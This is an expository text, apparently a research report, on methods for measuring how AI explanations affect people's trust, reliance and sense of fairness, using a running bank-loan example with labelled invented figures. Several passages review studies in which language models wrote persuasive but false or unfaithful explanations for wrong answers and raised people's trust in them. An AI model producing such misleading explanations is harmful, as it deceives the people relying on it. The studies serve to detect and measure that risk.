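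People were about equally satisfied with the AI assistant whether its explanations were placebic or actionable. An equivalence test put the two groups within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Tests of two other ratings, satisfaction with the practice session and perceived explanatory power, did not establish equivalence. Again, placebic explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice than no explanations did.

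Other experiments also give reason to doubt that empty explanations reliably increase trust. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert compared real explanations, placebo explanations and no explanations among 37 adolescents using a mathematics website. Real explanations produced higher scores than either alternative on a scale combining several aspects of trust, and placebo explanations did not differ significantly from no explanations. Poor explanations can even reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it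 gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

This makes the choice of placebo important. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends random explanations as one possible baseline when researchers compare several kinds. This baseline can be informative. In the hotel-review experiment, random highlighting helped people almost as much as real highlighting. But a random explanation may also mislead people, which makes the explanation under test look good merely because it did no harm. Shymanski and colleagues therefore consider random, misleading or false explanations generally inappropriate as a baseline. For loan officers, a better placebo would be a note that matches the real explanation in length, position and tone but only restates that the model calculated the score from the application. The bank can check beforehand that officers learn nothing from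 it.

### When an explanation should not raise trust

A placebo explanation is uninformative but not false, so a harder test is to attach a persuasive explanation to a wrong answer. If people are getting what they need from explanations, the persuasive explanation should not make them trust the wrong answer more.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. For 10 of the questions, the answer was right and the explanation valid. For the other 30, the answer was wrong and a language model had written an explanation to defend it. The researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of these explanations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7, and said they had based about 65% of their ratings mainly on the explanation. In those ratings, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and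 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations preserve nearly all the trust that people give to honest ones. That is true of the ratings they selected, but they excluded ratings that people based on prior knowledge, which favours the conclusion. Someone who recognises a wrong answer will often say that she relied on her own knowledge, so her rating is left out. Among the excluded ratings, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers, a statistically significant difference. People noticed some of the errors, mostly on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones.

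The experiment also had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations added. The persuasive text added nothing if the wrong answers would have scored 4.5 without it, but a full point if they would have scored 3.5. A complete design has four conditions, showing both right and wrong answers with and without an explanation. An explanation process passes if it does not raise trust in the wrong answers, and it contributes to appropriate reliance if it also raises trust in the right ones. Palod and colleagues used this design, so their table shows that a one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4.

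### When the explanation brings something else with it

Adding an explanation usually changes other things too. It makes the page longer, delays the decision, adds a screen or makes the tone friendlier, and any of these might affect people by itself. Researchers call this a bundled treatment.

The chess study had this problem because the rest of the screen blurred for a moment whenever an explanation appeared, which interrupted the two groups with explanations but not the third. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the resulting annoyance hid some of the differences they expected. The blurring affects H1 and H3, which involve the group without explanations, but it does not affect H4 in the same way, because both groups in that comparison saw the blur. In the e-learning experiment, by contrast, the real explanation included a chart of how many attempts other students had needed, while the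 placebo was a single sentence, so the chart's appearance may account for some of the extra trust.

The simplest remedy is to give every group the same extras. If the explanation takes 20 seconds to read, the control group's "continue" button can also stay inactive for 20 seconds. If the explanation is warm in tone, the placebo should be equally warm. When researchers want to know what each ingredient contributes, they can vary the ingredients independently. Suppose the bank tests real and placebic notes, each with and without a 20-second pause before the officer can decide. Here are invented approval rates for the files with missed rent, assuming that approvals of clean files stay the same throughout:

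| | No pause | 20-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Placebic note | 50% | 46% |
| Real note | 47% | 38% |

The real note with the pause lowers approvals by 12 points compared with the placebic note without it. If the bank had studied only those two groups, it would have attributed all 12 points to the note. The pause alone accounts for 4 points and the note's content alone for 3. The remaining 5 appear only when officers have both, presumably because they need the time to take in the note. The bank had set 5 points as the smallest effect of interest. The note's content lowers approvals by only 3 points without the pause, but by 8 with it. The bank should therefore introduce the two together, which it could not have learned by testing the note alone.

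### Is a placebo too artificial?

A bank's manager might object to a placebo group because she would never choose to send an empty note. She is choosing between the real note and no note, so she needs to know the difference between those two, and a placebo group would use up participants on a comparison the bank doesn't need. The Social Security figures strengthen her case. The actionable explanations improved accuracy by 0.53 years compared with the placebo, but by only 0.35 years compared with no explanations, which is what people would otherwise have had.

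She is right about the decision to introduce the note, and a study that can have only two groups should usually compare giving the note with giving none. But comparing the note with a placebo tests whether its content matters. If officers act the same way after an empty note, the bank has no reason to pay for an accurate one or to think that a more accurate one would help. It should also worry that the note will have the same effect when the score is wrong. This matters more for refused applicants, because a note that reassures people whatever it contains will also reassure those the bank has treated unfairly.

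Some deployers might choose to give a placebo explanation. Eiband and colleagues quote the worry that a company might offer an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". A letter telling an applicant only that she did not meet the lending criteria is already close to a placebo. If the bank claims that its notes help applicants understand their refusals, such a letter is a realistic comparison.

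## Measuring a change in trust and reliance

A loan officer who says she trusts her bank's scoring model may mean that she feels comfortable with it, that she thinks its scores are usually right, or that she usually follows them. One of these can be true without the others. She might dislike the model and doubt many of its scores, but follow them anyway because her manager expects it. Researchers who want to know whether a note explaining the score changes her trust need to measure her comfort with the model, her belief in its scores, and her use of them separately.

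To measure a stakeholder's attitude, evaluators can ask how far she agrees that the model is trustworthy. Her answer can't be wrong, because it only reports how she feels. To measure her belief about accuracy, they can ask how many of the model's next 100 scores will be right. If she says 90 and only 75 are right, she overestimated the model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. To measure her reliance, they have to watch what she does with the scores.

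Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that people can rely on advice without trusting its source. A customer may distrust her bank's adviser but still decide that the adviser's suggestion is her best option. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with an AI system, people who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often (r = 0.425), but stated trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Explanations can also change reliance without changing stated trust, as in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues described below.

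### What the questionnaires measure

In the shortest questionnaires that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed, people report only whether they trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. The longer scale by Jian and colleagues (2000) includes statements of both trust and suspicion. Hoffman and colleagues assembled their recommended scale from existing ones, mostly from one first used with a car's cruise control. The Trust in Automation questionnaire has separate subscales for different parts of trust. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used three of them, which cover the system's reliability and competence, how understandable and predictable it is, and overall trust in it.

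These subscales are useful because an explanation may affect only one of them. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who could explore explanations rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice. The explanations had no significant effect on ratings of the AI's competence or on overall trust.

Validation studies often report Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to a scale's items rise and fall together. A high alpha shows that the items measure something consistently, but not that they measure trust. Questions about whether users like the screen's design could also produce a high alpha. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless treat high alphas as evidence that trust scales are valid. Better evidence would be that scores rise when people use a reliable system and fall when they use an unreliable one.

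Hoffman and colleagues tried a test of this kind on a related scale for satisfaction with explanations. Eight volunteers gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30. The difference was large but only marginally significant (p < 0.08), so it is weak evidence that the scale is valid. One item on the scale is about whether the explanation lets people judge when to trust the system. This is close to what the loan officer wants, but from her answer the bank would learn only whether she thinks she can judge.

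Researchers have not settled whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale or two separate scales. If they are opposites, researchers can reverse the answers to the statements that express suspicion and average everything. But suppose one officer has no opinion and answers 4 out of 7 throughout. Another trusts the model with salaried applicants but is suspicious of how it treats self-employed ones, so she answers 6 to both kinds of statement. Reversing her answers to the suspicion statements turns those 6s into 2s. If the questionnaire has equal numbers of both kinds, her average is also 4, and the two officers look the same. Hoffman and colleagues think that such mixtures of trust and mistrust are normal in complex work. Reporting the two sets of statements separately is therefore safer, especially when a good explanation should increase both trust and suspicion.

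They also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, since an officer's trust may collapse after one absurd score and recover once she understands the cause. A single questionnaire at the end would miss the drop and recovery.

### A weak correlation

Most of the evidence that explanations increase trust is about stated trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. If the studies had all been experiments with two equal groups, that correlation would equal a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on a typical seven-point scale.

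The narrow interval is for the average correlation, but the correlations differ widely between studies. About 78% of the variation in their results (the I² statistic) reflects real differences rather than chance. The estimated variance of the true correlations, τ², is 0.009, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.095. In a new study of the same kind, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.01 and 0.37, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of a particular bank's note.

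It is also only a correlation. He and colleagues found that people who were generally inclined to trust technology gave higher ratings to their own understanding of the AI and to every aspect of their trust in it. In a study that measures explainability by asking people how well they understand a system, this tendency could produce a correlation even if the explanations did nothing. The paper reporting the correlation also counts 30 of its 90 studies as having measured trust through qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it does not make clear how these yielded correlation coefficients.

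Even if the note caused a change this large, the bank would not know whether to use it, because officers may already trust the model too much.

### Answering twice

A simple test of appropriate reliance is to compare how often people accept right and wrong advice, as Palod and colleagues did with exam questions. Schemmer and colleagues object that people's decisions may match the advice by coincidence. If the model passes an application that an officer would have approved anyway, her approval doesn't show whether she relied on the score.

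Schemmer and colleagues solve this with a two-stage task. The officer reads the file and makes a decision, then sees the score, with or without the note, and decides again. They exclude cases where her first decision already agreed with the advice. With only two possible answers, four outcomes remain.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | She corrects her mistake |
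| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She under-relies on the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She resists bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She over-relies on the advice |

Two measures follow:

- Correction rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice.
- Resistance rate = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice.

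Schemmer and colleagues call these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". Someone who always knew when to change her mind would score 100% on both.

The design has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind. But committing to an answer before seeing the score may make officers more reluctant to change it, and at a real bank they may see the score before they have formed an opinion. A bank that shows the score first should also test some officers that way and compare how often they accept right and wrong scores.

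### A worked example

Suppose two groups of officers judge comparable files, one with explanations and one without. In each group, the AI's advice is right in 100 cases where the officer's first answer was wrong, and wrong in 50 cases where the officer's first answer was right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
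| Right first answers kept | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Advice followed | 75 of 150 (50%) | 110 of 150 (73%) |
| Final answers right | 95 of 150 (63%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |

With the explanations, the correction rate rose by 20 points, but the resistance rate fell by 30 points, so officers became much worse at rejecting bad advice. They still got five more answers right overall, because they gained 20 corrections and lost 15 correct answers they would otherwise have kept. Reporting only the third row would hide the drop in resistance and make the explanations look like a great success, since officers followed the advice much more often.

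That small gain depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be the AI's error rate and *h* the share of first answers that are right, and assume that officers are as likely to be right at first when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The change in right answers per decision is then

0.20 × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *h*) − 0.30 × *e* × *h*.

The first term is the gain from extra corrections, and the second is the loss from weaker resistance. If the two rates stay the same as *e* and *h* vary, the explanations have these effects per 1,000 decisions:

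| AI's error rate | Officers right at first in 50% of cases | Officers right at first in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 more right answers | 12 more |
| 20% | 50 more | 16 fewer |
| 33% | 17 more | 53 fewer |
| 50% | 25 fewer | 100 fewer |

The explanations help the less skilled officers as long as the AI is wrong less than 40% of the time. They start to harm the more skilled officers' decisions when the AI is wrong about 14% of the time, because these officers have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to abandon. Researchers who test an explanation on novices could therefore recommend one that would make experts' decisions worse.

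The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally costly. In the earlier loan example, a default cost the bank £3,000 and a repaid loan earned it £1,000. If the 20 extra corrections were all for good applicants whom officers would have refused, and the 15 abandoned answers were all for bad applicants whom they now approved, the bank would gain £20,000 and lose £45,000. It would be £25,000 worse off, even though officers got five more answers right.

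For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures reliance by its payoff. It separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss that occurs when people can't tell when the AI is more likely than they are to be right. In the earlier experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, this analysis found that heatmaps and a plain statement of the model's accuracy led to similar losses from following the AI too often or too rarely, but people who saw the accuracy figure were better at telling when to follow the AI than people who saw heatmaps.

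### What the experiments found

Schemmer and colleagues also used hotel reviews. They gave 199 people 16 reviews each and asked them to pick out the fakes, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half of the advice was wrong. For about half of the participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.

| | Advice alone | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 29.6% | 38.9% |
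| Resistance rate | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Stated trust (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in corrections was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the fall in resistance was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more often, because that would have reduced resistance significantly. But their data can't rule out that explanation. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +5 points for the change in resistance, so resistance could have fallen by as much as corrections rose. Still, this is one of the more encouraging results in the field, and the trust questionnaire would not have detected it.

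Other kinds of explanation have produced the same trade-off as the worked example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples led to more corrections than explanations that only listed important features. But they reduced resistance by 1 to 25 points compared with no explanation.

He and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they could question the AI. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications each, with advice that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a scripted chat assistant, a version of that assistant that steered them towards the factors behind their own first decision, or an assistant run by a large language model. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's averages for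 accuracy and agreement with the AI.

| Group | Correction rate | Resistance rate | Final accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted assistant | 60% | 23% | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Steering assistant | 52% | 26% | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| Language-model assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% | 87% | 93% |

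All four kinds of explanation significantly reduced resistance. Only the scripted assistant produced significantly more corrections than advice alone, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The abstract says that the conversational interface led to higher trust than the dashboard, but the difference was not significant.

The resistance rates may exaggerate the harm. Each person received wrong advice on only three of ten applications, and their rate counts only the ones they had judged correctly at first. Some people may have had no such cases, and the control group's figures suggest that the analysis may have counted these people as zeros. The control group switched to the AI's answer in 31% of all disagreements, but its two rates imply switching 35% of the time after right advice and 43% after wrong advice. An overall figure would normally lie between the two. Researchers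 can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how to treat people without relevant cases, and by reporting total counts as well as averages.

The two calculated columns avoid the problem, and they support the paper's main conclusion. People with explanations accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and no group became better at telling the two apart. Accepting more advice may not have been a mistake, since accepting all of it would have given them 70% accuracy, more than any group achieved. As Schemmer and colleagues note, people who can't detect an adviser's errors should always follow either the adviser or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average. The explanations still failed at their purpose, which was to help people detect those errors.

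A combined score can hide this failure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. If people accept more advice of every kind, a combined score will rise whenever more of the advice is right than wrong.

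An average can also hide differences between people. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. With written explanations, people who had no experience of AI switched almost as often when the answer was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Experienced people switched 37% of the time when it was wrong and 51% when it was right. The paper did not test this difference statistically, but a bank with many new officers should check for it.

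Together, the experiments give little reason to expect that an explanation will improve decisions. A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant difference in performance between people who had AI advice with explanations and people who had it without. Explanations may still make a difference, since benefits in some experiments may have cancelled out harm in others. In the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, methods that make people think harder about the advice tended to help, but explanations based on examples or important features generally had no effect on appropriate reliance.

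### A ratio that depends on the AI's errors

Palod and colleagues also calculated what they call "false trust", the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong. The paper's introduction says that the AI's reasoning text and one-sided arguments for its answers significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. By the paper's own measure, the opposite happened:

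| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 43.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 43.6% |
| The full reasoning text | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure in the first row to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

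The one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, but it raised their acceptance of right answers even more, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell. False trust also depends on the AI's error rate. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, instead of half, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been about 9% without an explanation and 8% with the one-sided argument. Researchers should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, from which readers can calculate false trust for any error rate.

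### Fluent explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model computed. Afroogh and colleagues argue that explanations produced after the fact for opaque models are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a completely faithful one would make the model transparent. This standard is too strict for the bank, since a note correctly stating that the model doesn't use rent payments would be useful even if it left out everything else. But unknown faithfulness is a real problem for the officer, who can't compare the note with the model's calculations. She can only compare it with the file and her own ideas about lending, so a false account that fits these may convince her as easily as a true one.

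In a study by Palod and colleagues, one language model answered the exam questions and a different one then wrote the one-sided arguments, so the arguments could not have been records of how the first model reached its answers. Yet in 83% of cases participants said the arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the first model's own reasoning text. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This comparison is not experimental, and people may have called a text helpful when they already agreed with the answer, but it is a good reason not to use helpfulness ratings as evidence of appropriate reliance.

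The language-model assistant in the loan experiment raises the same concern. Its users were worse at choosing factors that matched the AI's actual priorities than users of the other three interfaces, and they had the lowest resistance rate. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do, but they did not test for it directly. Fluency doesn't always persuade people, though, as the Eurovision experiment showed.

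To find out whether faithfulness matters to officers, the bank can vary it while keeping the files and scores the same. Its model doesn't use missed rent payments. One group could receive an accurate note listing the factors the model used, and the other an equally long and polished note that falsely lists the applicant's rent record as a factor. Officers would then rate their trust, decide on each application, and predict how the score would change if the applicant had missed three more rent payments (the correct answer is that it wouldn't).

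If officers given the false note report more trust, expect the score to fall, and approve more applicants with missed rent, the note has increased their trust by misleading them about the model. If both groups predict the score equally well and make the same decisions, the officers are probably not using the notes' information about the model.

The choice of cases also matters, because officers who can easily work out the right decision alone may ignore the note. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve, and asked them beforehand whether they knew the answer. Participants who said they knew it were right about the AI's answer 80% of the time without any explanation.

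The task must still give people a fair chance to notice the AI's mistakes. If a wrong answer comes with a flawless argument and no evidence to check, even a careful reader can only guess. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a language model. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The bank could therefore include some files in which a wrong score comes with a note that contradicts the applicant's records. An officer should catch those errors by reading the note properly, but will miss them if merely reassured by it.

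## Measuring a change in fairness

A bank that sends refused applicants an explanatory note might report that the note improved fairness. That could mean any of four things. Applicants may feel the bank treated them more fairly, or they may have become better at telling a fair refusal from an unfair one. The loan officers who read the notes may be making fairer decisions, or the scoring model may have become fairer.

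| What might change | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Applicants feel fairly treated | Ratings on a questionnaire |
| Applicants can tell a fair refusal from an unfair one | Share of fair and unfair refusals they judge correctly |
| Officers decide more fairly | Gap between groups in the officers' decisions |
| The model is fairer | Gap between groups in the model's own scores or recommendations |

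In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) ask anyone who claims that explanations improve fairness to specify the kind of explanation, the fairness goal, how the explanation is supposed to help, and which stakeholder benefits. According to *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, studies of fairness rely primarily on people's ratings, and only a few examine whether people follow a model's unfair recommendations.

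### Feeling fairly treated

Questionnaires usually ask people how much they agree with a set of statements. For informational fairness, which concerns the explanation people receive, one statement is "I understand the process by which the decision was made." For procedural fairness, which concerns how the decision was made, one is "The AI's procedures are free of bias." For distributive fairness, which concerns who gets what, a bank could ask whether the applicant deserved the result.

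Keeping these apart is useful because different changes affect different kinds of fairness. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had 267 people read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had refused. The researchers varied four parts of the story:

- Kim either got no explanation or learned how much each piece of information had counted and what would have led to approval.
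- The system was either fully automated or had a bank employee check the decisions it was least sure of.
- Kim either could not contest the refusal, could object and send new information, or could ask for a fresh decision by a different person.
- The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The right to contest the refusal raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for 14% of the variation in them, measured the same way. The study found no effect of human oversight on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The study tested only a limited kind of oversight, in which a person saw only the doubtful cases. When asked what would make the process fairer, many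 participants wanted more human involvement, whether or not their version of the story already had some.

The two positive results are less impressive than they look. Explanations had their largest effect on the item about whether the bank had given thorough information, which mostly reflects participants recognizing that an explanation had been given. The effect on whether Kim would understand the decision was about a quarter as large (7% against 29%). The right to contest likewise had its largest effect on the item about whether the decision could be corrected. Even with an appeal, participants thought Kim had little say in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of Kim's voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 and −0.65 with the two kinds of appeal.

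In an earlier loan experiment, ratings rose with the amount of information people received. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, showed 397 people two refused applications each and varied how much information they gave about the decisions.

| What participants saw | Informational fairness (out of 5) | Trustworthiness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
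| The factors the system used | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| The factors, ranked by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| The ranked factors and three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 |

One of the five informational fairness items asked participants whether they had enough information to judge if the procedures were fair, but the study did not test whether they could. Schoeffer and colleagues chose not to measure how fair the system was, because they were studying perceptions. Some participants did use the extra information critically. One who had seen the fullest explanation called it unfair that the system considered gender, its least important factor, and wanted to know how much difference gender made.

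### The effect of getting the loan

People tend to rate a process as fairer when it gives them what they want, an effect called outcome favourability. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites a meta-analysis in which favourability explained 24% of the variation in people's satisfaction with a task. Favourability can easily outweigh the effect of an explanation. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of students in Bangladesh, describes an experiment that compared five styles of explanation. The explanations generally improved understanding, but ratings of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation.

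This can distort a comparison if the two groups have different approval rates. Suppose that the bank asks all its applicants to rate its fairness from 1 to 7, with these invented results:

| Average rating | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Refused applicants | 2.9 | 3.5 |

If the bank approved half of each group, the average rating would be 4.25 without the note and 4.60 with it, a rise of 0.35. But suppose the bank introduced the note in a month when it had more money to lend, and approved 70% of the applicants who received the note. Their average would be 5.04, so the note would seem to have raised ratings by 0.79, but more than half of that rise would have come from the extra approvals. The bank can avoid this by assigning the note at random and reporting approved and refused applicants separately. Separate figures would also show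 that the note barely changed the ratings of approved applicants but raised those of refused applicants by 0.6.

Yurrita and colleagues limited the problem by telling participants that someone else, Kim, had been refused a home loan. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that participants might have reacted differently if they had been refused a loan themselves.

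### Telling fair from unfair

Even a rating untouched by favourability can't show whether people noticed anything true about the system. To find that out, researchers need cases with a known answer. In the loan study, participants judge refusals against the panel's rule that an applicant's address should make no difference, and half of the refusals break it. Here are invented results for two different notes:

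| | No note | Reassuring note | Informative note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair refusals called unfair | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| Fair refusals called unfair | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| All refusals called unfair | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Correct judgments | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The reassuring note makes the bank look much better, because people call only a quarter of its refusals unfair. But they judge no more refusals correctly, because they have become less suspicious of fair and unfair ones alike. The informative note meets the earlier target of 10 percentage points, although it leads people to call more refusals unfair overall. A bank that measured only how fair its refusals seemed would wrongly choose the reassuring note.

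Experiments have found that explanations can raise or lower fairness ratings. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, describes a study in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that an algorithm had divided things unevenly, and raised it when they helped people see that the division was equal. A good explanation should change ratings in this way, but an average across both situations could have shown no effect.

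In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people detect direct bias, where the model uses a protected characteristic such as sex, but not indirect bias, where it uses something that stands in for one. The explanations also tended to make people agree more with the model's biases. A note that lists an applicant's postcode among the factors will not alert her to indirect ethnic discrimination unless she knows that the postcode largely reveals ethnicity. A test should therefore include refusals caused by direct bias and refusals caused by indirect bias, and report the results separately.

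### Deciding more fairly

To learn whether a note makes officers fairer, the bank has to compare their decisions about different groups. One common measure counts only applicants who would repay and compares how often each group is wrongly turned down:

Gap = | (creditworthy women refused ÷ all creditworthy women) − (creditworthy men refused ÷ all creditworthy men) |

The vertical bars mean that the gap is positive whichever group does worse. The bank should report the two error rates as well as the gap, because a gap can close in very different ways, as in this invented example:

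| | Creditworthy women refused | Creditworthy men refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Note A | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Note B | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

Note A helps women. Note B helps nobody and makes things worse for men, yet its gap is just as small.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) used gaps like this to study decisions about jobs in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies, each with an AI's recommendation, and say whether the person was a professor or a teacher. The AI was wrong about six of them, always in line with gender stereotypes. It mistook three women who were professors for teachers, and three men who were teachers for professors.

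One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender instead, such as "husband" and "wife". The highlights came from two real models, one trained on each set of words. The researchers had chosen biographies on which both models made the same recommendations, so any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

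The explanations had a large effect on perceived fairness. People who saw job-related words rated the AI's procedures 3.53 out of 5 for fairness, compared with 2.54 for people who saw gendered words. This response is reasonable, since using the word "wife" to work out someone's job does look like an unfair procedure. The explanations also changed how much people relied on the AI. According to Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words than when they saw job-related ones.

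Explanations did not make people better at spotting wrong advice. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences were not statistically significant. People who saw gendered words overrode good recommendations as well as bad ones, and became more likely to call a woman a professor whether or not she was one.

This still narrowed the gap between the sexes. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered words highlighted, the gap was 9.7 points, because people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. With job-related words highlighted, the gaps widened. The explanations that made the AI seem fairer led to less fair decisions, at least by this measure, so researchers who had asked only about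 perceptions would have recommended them.

Across both groups with explanations, people who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. The researchers asked about fairness after the task, so people may have rated the AI less fair because they had often disagreed with it, rather than overriding it because they felt it was unfair. The sizes of the gaps also depend on the biographies, which the researchers selected so that the AI's mistakes would follow stereotypes. The comparison between explanations is more informative than the 19 points.

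### Whether the system itself is fair

The bank can apply the same formula to the model's own recommendations, before any officer sees them. An explanation doesn't change the model, so it can narrow the gap in those recommendations only by helping someone find and remove the bias. Testing that would require a different experiment. Researchers would give the explanations to only some development teams, have all the teams try to fix the same biased model, and measure the gap in each repaired version.

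Researchers also have to decide which gap should close. Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two districts, and that 80 would repay in the first and 60 in the second. A perfect model would approve exactly those people. Its error rates would be zero in both districts, but its approval rates would differ by 20 points. To close that gap by approving 70 from each district, the model would have to refuse 10 applicants in the first who would repay and approve 10 in the second who would not. A note that led officers towards equal approval rates would therefore make their decisions fairer as measured by approval rates but less fair as measured by error rates.

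Whether people think a difference is fair depends on what they think caused it. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate possible versions of a system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race was right 88% of the time and one trained only on the second was right 78% of the time. Participants rated a combined system that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the original difference.

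Participants preferred equal accuracy in the combined system when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to judge a combined system that kept the difference as fairer. The paper is less clear about the effect of having more training data for one race. Its abstract suggests that this made people more accepting of a difference, but its introduction says they were less accepting when they blamed imbalanced data. The participants were an unusual group, recruited largely through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, its graduate residences and data science networks.

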